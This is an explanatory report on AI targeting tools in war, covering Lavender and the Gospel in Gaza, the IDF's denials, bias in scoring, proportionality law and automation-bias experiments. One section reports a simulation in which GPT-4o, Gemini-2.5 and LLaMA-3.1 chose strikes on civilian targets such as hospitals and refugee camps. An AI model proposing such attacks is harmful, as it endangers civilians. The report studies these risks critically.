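One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. At that pace, one person could get through 37,000 names in a little over five working weeks. The check would catch an error only if Lavender had marked a woman. In the invented example, where everyone scored is a man, it would remove none of the 9,600 civilians. The same officer told the Guardian of having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Not all the sources thought this was bad, and one trusted the machine over colleagues who were grieving for people killed on 7 October.

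A second system, Where's Daddy?, tracked the listed men and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. The officers said the army attacked them there, usually at night, because a private house was the easiest place to find them. Their families were often inside, and the army set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, identifies buildings as targets in roughly the way Lavender identifies people. An earlier +972 report, which The Conversation summarised, described it as generating targets "almost automatically". The military told reporters that the Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

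The Israeli army announced that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. That total was more than twice the number attacked in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a polemical essay in +972, connects this pace with political pressure. The essay repeats a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. According to that account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and asked why it hadn't struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Such pressure also affects accuracy, because the quickest way to add targets to a list is to lower the threshold for including them.

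### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denies using AI to identify terrorists or to estimate who might be one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on the military operatives of terrorist organisations, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders must assess the military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. It also rejects outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

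A longer IDF statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, updated October 2026), sets out a procedure in which a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Habsora, which the IDF first used in an operation in 2021, combines data from many sources and suggests objects for the analyst to research. The analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion and may not rely on the suggestion alone. An entry in Lavender also cannot be the sole ground for treating someone as a target. The IDF argues that it needs these tools because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them among civilians, and that the tools reduce errors by giving analysts more of the relevant intelligence.

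UPI (2024) questioned whether a database of operatives differs from a list of targets, given that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. The two differ if analysts do what the IDF describes, because a database can contain mistaken or unconfirmed entries, which analysts are supposed to find before anyone proposes an attack. If they skip that step, the database works as a target list.

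### What has been confirmed since

The IDF's statements mostly describe rules, while the officers describe practice in the first weeks of the war. Both could be accurate, since an army can require an independent examination and still have staff who spend 20 seconds on it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that such haste would result from pressure for targets, fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking).

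Statements by the IDF and one of its officers now support some of the reporting. The IDF acknowledges Lavender and Habsora by name and accepts that its analysts use them when looking for targets. In April 2024 the Guardian reported on a talk that an Israeli colonel had given at Tel Aviv University in 2023. The colonel described taking a known group of militants, calculating features from their circles of contacts, ranking other people and setting a threshold. The colonel said the army had used this method in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads, and stressed that people made the decisions. This account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. But the talk concerned a 2021 operation, so it cannot show how officers used Lavender in 2023.

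The error rate, the 20 seconds and the figure of 37,000 still rest on anonymous testimony, and the 20 seconds comes from a single officer. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that the accounts were unverified. Abraham has said that a claim based only on testimony needs at least three sources. This is a sensible safeguard, but it does not replace records. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that outsiders without privileged access can hardly tell exactly what part software played in a particular attack.

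More witnesses have come forward since. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) introduce their documentary of the same name, for which they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They write that in many cases the target turned out not to have been in the house. The film makes the earlier reports more credible but does not independently confirm them, because those reports had already drawn on some of the same interviews.

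The IDF first responded to the film by rejecting the allegations and objecting that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served, or in what role. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF issued a detailed rebuttal on 1 October 2026, denying that it had let AI select targets or ignored the outcomes of strikes. The rebuttal also dismissed the testimony as uncorroborated and the witnesses as junior intelligence personnel, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). The witnesses' junior rank is a good reason to doubt their claims about national strategy, but gives much less reason to doubt their accounts of how long they spent on each name.

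Whether the use of Lavender was lawful depends on which account of the checks is right. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis that finds Lavender violates IHL. If officers checked only a target's sex when they could have checked more, they did not do everything feasible to verify the target, and the attacks broke the duty of precaution. An analyst who followed the IDF's published procedure would have met that duty far better.

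### Which civilians the errors fall on

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 120,000 of the 480,000 civilians in the example are men aged between 18 and 30, and that the system wrongly flags 5 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the others. The average error rate is still 2 per cent, but 6,000 of the 9,600 people wrongly flagged are young men. Young men therefore account for more than 60 per cent of the mistakes, although they are only a quarter of the civilians.

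Much of this bias comes from the training examples. The known fighters are those the service has found in the places it watches. If it has watched one district for years, living there will raise a person's score. Where an armed group recruits mainly from one ethnic group, belonging to that ethnic group can also raise a person's score. Deleting ethnicity from the data does little to reduce the bias, because surnames, dialects and neighbourhoods carry much the same information.

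The higher scores may be accurate on average, since more men from that group do fight, but civilians in the group then face a greater risk than other civilians because of what their neighbours do. No imperfect system can easily avoid this. If a given score means the same probability of being a fighter in every group, a group with more fighters will generally also have a larger share of its civilians above the threshold.

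Gender bias can enter after the scoring, through the checks. The officers described checking that a target was male. This kept women off the list, but it didn't protect men who weren't fighters or women who were at home when the bomb fell. On its own, the check would also approve a fifteen-year-old boy as a target.

For people with disabilities, the main problem is often a lack of data. A test sample of 500 people might include five who use crutches, too few to measure how often the system misjudges people who use them. A program trained on few images of people with crutches might label a crutch in drone footage as a rifle. A deaf man who never makes voice calls has an unusual phone record, and a man with an intellectual disability may walk towards soldiers when everyone else runs away. An algorithm that treats unusual behaviour as suspicious would put both at risk of being targeted.

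Human analysts have prejudices too, but developers can measure software's errors group by group and correct some of them. To do so, they need to know which of the people the software flagged were civilians, and after a strike, finding out requires an investigation. A force that assumes every man of fighting age killed in a strike was a fighter will never detect the software's bias.

### Applying the presumption of civilian status to a score

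Article 50(1) presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. This presumption initially applies to everyone a system scores, and a high score would have to remove the doubt to overcome it.

The Protocol gives no figure for doubt, but armed forces could try to set one, such as a 95 per cent probability that the person is a fighter. Britain's 1998 declaration applies the presumption of civilian status only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information, but does not quantify that doubt. With a fixed figure of 95 per cent, a commander who approved attacks on 10,000 men, each just meeting it, would have little doubt about any one of them but should expect about 500 to be civilians. Ben Daniel objects to the law of war on roughly these grounds, arguing that it is applied to attacks one at a time and so tells us almost nothing about the result of thousands.

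Occasional errors alone can't disqualify the scores, because human analysts also make mistakes, and a rule that demanded certainty would forbid almost every attack on a fighter without a uniform. A better objection is that an attacker who stops at the score has often left doubt that more work would remove. At the original threshold, 35 per cent of the flagged men are civilians. Suppose analysts then gather fresh evidence and apply a check that 90 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the civilians would pass. That leaves 16,200 fighters and 960 civilians, and the civilian share falls below 6 per cent.

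The second check helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first's. The nurse will still look like a courier to an analyst who rereads the same location records, but a source in the neighbourhood might know about the dressings. Article 57 requires such a check where it is feasible. If it isn't, perhaps because the man is about to disappear into a crowd, and serious doubt remains, the presumption requires the attacker to treat him as a civilian. Soldiers who see him firing at them, by contrast, have direct evidence of what he is doing.

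On this reading, a high score can justify investigating someone but is never enough to justify attacking him. The IDF's published procedure has almost the same rule, which forbids analysts to rely solely on Lavender. The legal argument over Gaza is therefore largely about facts, above all whether officers made the checks that the IDF says its rules required.

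## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Even if every man on a target list were a fighter, an attack on one of them could still be disproportionate because of the civilians it would kill. To apply the rule of proportionality, someone has to forecast the civilian harm and then judge whether it is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can help a great deal with the forecast. The judgement is harder to hand over because deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and no treaty specifies how much advantage justifies a given number of deaths.

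### Forecasting civilian deaths

At its simplest, a collateral damage estimate multiplies the area a bomb endangers by the population density and the share of people there who would be killed. Suppose the bomb for the invented cold store endangers everyone within 4,000 square metres, and a population table gives one person per 1,000 square metres for such a district at night. Four people would be in danger, and if the bomb kills half of them, the forecast is two deaths. At noon, with ten people per 1,000 square metres, the forecast would be twenty. American forces have long used such tables, together with software that models the blast.

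*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* lists estimating civilian harm among the tasks that AI may take on. Machine learning could well improve these estimates, for instance by replacing an old census figure with a count from the previous night's drone footage. But some errors come from what the method leaves out. Estimating tools often ignore secondary explosions. Suppose such a tool predicts two deaths from a strike on a cold store suspected of holding rockets. If the store is full of rockets, that estimate is too low. The estimate is more reliable if the store holds only apples, but then it should not be bombed. Estimates also tend to omit later deaths, such as those from illness after a strike cuts off clean water.

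Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that some of the systems Israel used in Gaza often misjudged how many people were present, Fortune reported. A Reuters summary of a later New York Times investigation, carried by Nukta, mentions a "crude statistical model" for assessing the risk to civilians. In an invented example of how such a model could fail, a program takes the ten residents registered at a house and halves the number to five, on the assumption that half the district has fled. But the family stayed and took in nine cousins, so nineteen people are asleep inside. The estimate for this house would be badly wrong even if half the district had fled.

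A forecast of civilian deaths has a correct answer, even if nobody checks it, so errors can be found. If staff count the dead after fifty strikes that were each forecast to kill four civilians and find an average of twelve, the next commander given a forecast of four should expect twelve.

### When the same number describes different risks

Two more invented attacks have the same expected value, which is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. In the first, the bomb is certain to kill a caretaker's family of four living inside the target. In the second, the target is beside a bus stop, and there is a one in ten chance that the bomb will kill forty passengers on a waiting bus. A program that shows only the expected value, four, would make the attacks look identical, although the second would most likely kill nobody.

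The difference affects what the attacker has to do. Twenty more minutes of drone footage could show whether the bus is coming, so the duty to take feasible precautions may well require the attacker to wait. Watching the caretaker's house for longer would not help the family; only a different weapon, a different target or a decision not to attack would.

Additional Protocol I refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", but does not specify whether a commander should use the average, the most likely outcome or the worst plausible one. Suppose one attack would kill about four civilians, while another, by a bus stop, has a 10% chance of hitting a bus and killing 40 but would otherwise kill nobody. Using the most likely outcome would ignore the risk to the bus, even if a force took that risk every day. Using the worst outcome would make the attack by the bus stop look ten times as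 bad as the other. The average is more useful over a long campaign. A hundred attacks of either kind would kill about 400 people, though the total for those by a bus stop could easily be 280 or 520. For a single attack, a commander needs to see the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

### Why the forecast does not settle what is excessive

Suppose a strike is forecast as certain to kill four civilians. If the target is a loaded rocket launcher about to fire on soldiers crossing a river, most military lawyers would probably accept that the deaths are not excessive. If it is a lorry carrying spare tyres to a unit that already has plenty, the deaths are plainly excessive. A target's value can also change within days. A bridge that an enemy column must cross on Monday may have very little military value by Thursday, after the column has taken another road, even though the estimate of deaths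 is the same.

If an attack on a launcher is expected to kill four civilians, the attacker must consider whether those deaths can be avoided before judging whether they are excessive. If the launcher will soon move to an empty field and the soldiers it threatens can delay their crossing, attacking now would breach the duty of precaution, however great the military advantage. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in the law of targeting, makes this order central to *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, which argues that attackers must exhaust precautions before and during any assessment of proportionality. A program that only compares the forecast number of deaths with an acceptable number does not check whether the deaths could be avoided.

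Programmers could still write software that produces a verdict. Staff might give the launcher 50 points and the lorry one, and allow one civilian death for every five points. The program would then accept up to ten deaths for the launcher and none for the lorry. But the staff would have made the judgement when they chose the points and the rate. No measurement could show that the rate should be five points per death instead of three or twenty. The staff would also have to change the launcher's points once the soldiers were across the river.

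Developers could avoid choosing a rate at which to trade civilian harm against military advantage by training a model on attacks that commanders approved or refused. Such a model would predict what commanders tend to approve, so if they had approved too many attacks, it would reproduce that error.

Governments often use numbers to compare unlike things. Road engineers, for example, put a money value on a life when they decide which junctions to rebuild. A fixed rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage would also be more consistent than commanders, who can disagree about identical facts. That consistency is an advantage, but the rate would only record a judgement that people had already made. Drivers also benefit from the roads and can vote against the government that set the value, while civilians in a town under attack have no such influence over the enemy's military staff.

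Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so the law relies on a person's judgement to compare them. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal suggested that the relative values given to each should be those of a "reasonable military commander". Reasonable commanders can differ, so the standard allows a range of answers, but some attacks fall outside it. Software could usefully flag these attacks, such as one forecast to kill sixty civilians to destroy one lorry. It would be much less useful for attacks within the range, where commanders most need help.

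### Whether numbers displace judgement

Taylor Kate Woodcock, whose doctoral thesis examines how machine learning affects legal decisions in war, thinks these systems affect more than the accuracy of any single figure. Woodcock argues in an interview for the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026) that weighing lives takes knowledge, experience, intuition and values, and that commanders need "space to hesitate", which fast systems can take away. The thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), argues that people may still be able to decide while the software shapes their "choice architectures", the way their options are laid out.

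Suppose a commander's screen shows three possible attacks. The first has a 95 per cent chance of success and would kill twelve civilians, the second has a 90 per cent chance and would kill five, and the third has a 60 per cent chance and would kill two. The second looks moderate, and many people would choose it. But even if every figure is correct, the commander could miss the best choice, because the screen doesn't show options such as waiting, sending a patrol or leaving the target alone.

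Woodcock also worries about what will come to count as reasonable, since the law judges commanders on the information available to them. If an opaque system makes errors that no commander could foresee in a particular case, relying on it may look reasonable each time, even though everyone knows that it sometimes errs. The worry is well founded, but a commander who knows that recent forecasts were a third of the true toll can't reasonably take the next one at face value. Commanders won't know this if their force never counts the dead.

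*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) examines the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths up to which an officer may approve a strike without asking someone more senior. Dorsey argues that such values turn civilian harm into a numerical tolerance, and that AI extends the same logic by producing estimates faster and for many more targets. One risk is anchoring, in which the first figure people see pulls their later judgements towards it. If the first estimate is twenty deaths and a smaller bomb reduces it to twelve, twelve may feel like restraint even where it is excessive.

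*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* similarly argues that using AI makes targeting law itself more mechanical. Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), warns that legal reasoning may turn into optimisation without users of these systems noticing. A program that optimises for military advantage per civilian death will always rank some attack first, even when the proportionality rule requires a commander to refuse every attack on the list. Greipl does not oppose the technology, and expects it to help most with decisions well above the level of a single strike.

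Estimates and cut-off values are much older than the current systems, and there are good reasons to use them. A commander without a formal estimate still has some figure in mind, and it is probably too low. A lawyer can question a written estimate, and investigators can later compare it with the number of civilians killed. A cut-off value can also stop a junior officer from approving a very deadly strike alone. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives two American examples: 30 expected civilian deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Strikes above those figures needed approval from as high as the Secretary of Defense. American forces had dropped such values from their doctrine by 2018.

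A cut-off value for forecast civilian deaths helps only if officers still weigh the strikes that fall below it. Suppose the cut-off is 30 and bombing a lorry of tyres is expected to kill four civilians. If the officer still asks whether four deaths are too many for that target, the cut-off adds a check on the deadliest strikes without replacing the officer's judgement. If any forecast below 30 counts as approval, the officer will bomb the lorry without asking. AI makes this second practice more likely because it increases the number of proposed strikes, and officers may eventually have time only to compare each forecast with the cut-off.

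### Limits on single strikes and the total

A limit on the civilian deaths forecast for each strike does not limit the total across many strikes. With a limit of 20 deaths per strike, staff would record full compliance for a hundred strikes whether the combined forecast was 50 deaths or 1,900. The total would be 50 if ten strikes were expected to kill five civilians each and the other ninety none, and 1,900 if every strike were expected to kill nineteen.

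The law also applies mainly to each attack separately, though states have not always wanted it to. In its 1998 declaration on the Protocol, Britain stated that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not only of isolated parts. This is sensible because one strike in a coordinated operation may achieve little alone. But an attacker who counts the advantage of the whole operation should also count all the civilian deaths it causes, not only those from a single strike.

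### The limits reported in Gaza

Two of the Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative Lavender marked. They said it had permitted none in earlier assassinations of low-ranking militants. On several occasions, the army authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians to assassinate a battalion or brigade commander. The AI Incident Database reproduces this part of the investigation.

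The New York Times reported a similar limit in December 2024. According to the Reuters summary that Dawn carried, the army authorised mid-ranking officers, immediately after the attack of 7 October 2023, to strike a wide range of military targets at a risk of up to 20 civilian deaths. They could therefore attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to select targets, according to GDN Online. This is a much broader base than Abraham's six officers and makes the figure of 20 considerably more credible.

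The army confirmed to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement but said it had consistently used lawful means and methods, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. It added that Hamas embeds itself among civilians and makes no effort to follow the law of war. Israel had earlier said that commanders assess the advantage and harm of every strike. If that is accurate, the figure of 20 civilians was a ceiling, and commanders still had to judge each strike that fell below it. But Dorsey quotes an officer, one of Abraham's sources, who recalled that the army could bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, even if 20 civilians would be killed, without special permission, and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist".

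A limit of 20 is not unlawful in itself, because some targets may justify 20 deaths. But it is hard to see how one low-ranking fighter asleep at home would normally justify that many when his side has tens of thousands of others. Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians makes more civilian deaths likely in any attack, but it does not make a junior fighter more valuable. The possible totals are also alarming. Under this limit, killing 1,000 junior fighters could have meant 15,000 civilian deaths, at 15 per fighter, though this is not a count of actual deaths.

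According to Dawn, the army had also capped the number of civilians its strikes could put at risk each day, but it removed that cap. A daily cap would seem to restrict total harm in a way that limits on single strikes do not, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, said that mid-level officers might have read it as a "quota" of permissible deaths, Ynet reports. After the cap was removed, the authorities in Gaza often reported more than 500 deaths a day, though it is unclear how many of the dead were fighters or had died earlier. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, which amounts to at least 2,040 deaths.

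The newspaper describes two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Before attacking his house in 2014, the army telephoned neighbours and used a "roof knock", a procedure for warning residents of a coming strike. He survived. In 2023 it attacked without warning and killed him along with 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. The Forward links his earlier escape to the warnings, so giving them had a military disadvantage. No collateral damage estimate can determine how many of his relatives' deaths could be justified by avoiding that disadvantage.

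### How language models chose targets

Large language models can now draft plans of attack, so it matters which attacks they propose. Drinkall tested three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, in a simulated air war. Six fictional countries, all run by the same model, each chose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. The menu had 30 actions, from diplomacy to bombing. Fifteen were strikes, five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations. (In law an object is either a military objective or it isn't, so the dual-use strikes could have been lawful or unlawful depending on the circumstances.)

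Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Drinkall counted the civilian and dual-use strikes and assigned each type of target a fixed number of deaths, averaged from three real attacks on that type. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a residential city as 221. Drinkall then used these figures to calculate the average deaths per civilian or dual-use strike and to identify the deadliest such strike in each simulation.

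| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models attacked civilian targets, though rarely, given that the six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation. Even one deliberate attack on a refugee camp would be a war crime if people carried it out. LLaMA-3.1 clearly attacked civilian targets the most. With only 30 simulations per model, the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be due to chance, as could the differences in dual-use strikes. LLaMA-3.1's worst strikes were also deadlier than GPT-4o's. The region had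 little effect on civilian strikes, although Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea.

The rise in deaths per strike is harder to interpret. The models may have become more tolerant of civilian harm, or they may have been reacting to a worsening war, as human planners might. Drinkall did not test human planners for comparison. The menu may also have led to more violence, since half of its actions were strikes.

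The benchmark doesn't measure proportionality, because it assigns no value to military advantage. A strike on a railway station counts as 30 deaths whether the trains carry an armoured division or civilians. The averages, like a limit on each strike, also don't account for total deaths. A model that bombed forty railway stations would kill 1,200 people but average only 30 deaths per strike, compared with 221 for a model that bombed one residential city and nothing else.

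These models are old by late 2026 standards, and armed forces may use versions adapted for military work, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current system would propose. The finding that the models differ is more durable, because all three had the same options in the same war. A force that replaces one supplier's model with another's could change how much civilian harm its draft plans involve, even if no commander has decided to accept more.

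## How people defer to machine advice, and what reduces it

If a language model proposes bombing a refugee camp, the proposal causes harm only if a person adopts it. Armed forces that use decision support therefore depend on people to notice when the software is wrong. In experiments, people often fail to notice, but how often depends heavily on who they are and what they can check.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

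*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that one should rely on it. Both definitions depend on how accurate the machine is, so agreeing with it is not in itself a bias.

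Suppose an analyst and a program both judge whether buildings hold weapons. The analyst is right 80 per cent of the time and the program 95 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they would disagree about 230 times, and the program would be right in about 190 of those, so it would be sensible for the analyst to always side with the program. Suppose the fighting then moves to a city with unfamiliar buildings, where the program's accuracy falls to 60 per cent while the analyst's stays at 80. They would now disagree about 440 times, and the analyst would be right in about 320 of those. Always siding with the program would now be automation bias, even though the screen might look the same as before.

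Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Bombing a cold store that held only apples because a model flagged it would be an error of commission. An analyst would make an error of omission by not looking for a clinic next door because the software didn't mark one.

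Both biases have contributed to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that usually left the automated settings on. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example of the opposite bias. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

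### Why people defer

The simplest reason people defer to machine advice is lack of time. An officer can accept a recommendation in a second, but checking it against other evidence may take an hour. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that short decision windows can turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The group also accepts that there is a serious case for military AI, because it processes information at a scale and speed no human team can match. But the same speed reduces the time people have to check its recommendations.

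People also defer because many outputs come without an explanation that anyone could test. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog raises the same problem. An officer who disagrees with a colleague can ask for reasons and find the weak one. A bare score of 0.83 comes with no reasons to examine, so an officer who doubts it has only a general unease to go on and tends to accept the score.

How software presents options also matters, as Woodcock argued about proportionality. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an article from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, urges governments to study how these systems shape what commanders see and how quickly they act. A map marker labelled "unverified, last seen 12 days ago" would prompt a different question from a plain red one, even if both rested on the same data.

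Officers may also have a personal reason to follow the machine's advice. Suppose an officer refuses to approve the strike on the cold store, and two days later rockets fired from it kill six soldiers. Investigators would find the officer's refusal in the file next to a score of 0.83. If the officer approves the strike and the store held only apples, the officer can cite the score as an excuse. This incentive is plausible, but the main experiments could not test it because no participant had a career at stake. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which could make refusing a strike feel safer.

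### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues say their study provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, completed a survey that took about 12 minutes. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in this comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university, but they came from nine countries, not just the United States.

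Respondents compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they answered, received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

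The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice (estimated share of rounds in which the AI was wrong) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
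| Did not switch when the AI was right (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, a statistically significant difference. It remained when the researchers adjusted for sex, age, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. On balance, the cadets also disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

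Kahn and colleagues count the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that rejecting good advice was far more common than accepting bad advice. But the totals suggest that this row includes rounds in which the respondent had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. The cadets had about 516 easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was correct in roughly half of them, and the cadets kept their answer in 229 of those. Since they were good at the task, many of these answers were probably already right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. It is therefore weak evidence of how often people reject good advice that contradicts their own answer.

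The study also can't establish why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and combat decisions, but it also selects its students, and these cadets volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit. ChatGPT was released during the three years between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely explanation but say they have not proved it.

### Earlier experiments

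The 702 members of the public came from the earlier survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, which covered 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Across all advice, people changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the chance of switching depended on a person's background in AI (their knowledge, familiarity and experience). It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most.

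Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as showing that a little knowledge of AI is dangerous, because beginners know enough to be impressed but too little to recognise its limits. They may be right, but they measured switching, which includes switching from a wrong answer to a right one. The results at the top of the scale also come from few people. Only 25 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly, and among the cadets, 33 of 236 did.

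Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. In their first experiment, 135 people were reminded that mistakes could kill children, then took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

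The robot's advice was random, though the participants didn't know it. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent initially to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, barely better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. A second experiment, with virtual robots of varying human likeness, also found reversals in most cases and slightly more trust in the most humanlike robot.

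The participants deferred to the robot selectively. They were more likely to keep their first answer if they had felt confident in it, and more likely to switch to the robot's if their own had been wrong. People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more. As with the analyst and the program, siding with the robot made sense only if it was more accurate than the person, but the participants had no evidence that it was, and the robot had told them that it was fallible.

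The percentages from the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the figures for the cadets seem to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI made the same mistake. Still, the gap is very wide, and one likely reason is that the cadets could look at the wing again, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. The experiments also differed in their participants, advisers and much else, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

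### What surveys and simulations leave out

Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not model how armed forces identify targets. The aircraft task is closer to that work, but a cadet at a laptop is not frightened, exhausted or grieving for friends killed that week, and has no commander waiting for an answer. Cadets are also not yet officers, and Kahn and colleagues want to see the experiment repeated with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services, who may do better or worse.

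The two experiments also did not test people who had used a machine for months. The advice in both was wrong about half the time. A system that unreliable would probably not stay in use for long, while one that errs once in fifty cases gives its users weeks of practice at agreeing with it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with aids that are consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. Officers who have used a good system for a year may therefore be worse than the cadets at catching its rare mistakes. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, because respondents could revise an answer only if they received advice.

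Aircraft recognition also has a right answer, unlike much of what a commander must decide. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers, provides some evidence on ethical military decisions. Participants often doubted that a robot had any moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the robot blindly. This is only partly reassuring, because people are not always aware of what has influenced them, and someone may reject a machine's moral advice while accepting its claim that a building is a depot.

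Records from real operations would be better evidence, especially logs of how often officers rejected a recommendation and how often those rejections were correct. Without them, outsiders argue over testimony. Kahn and colleagues, for example, cite the Washington Post to argue that early reports of approvals within seconds in Gaza were probably wrong.

### Whether human approval is a safeguard

The argument about rubber stamps came up at a congressional hearing on military AI and human rights on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human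 Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

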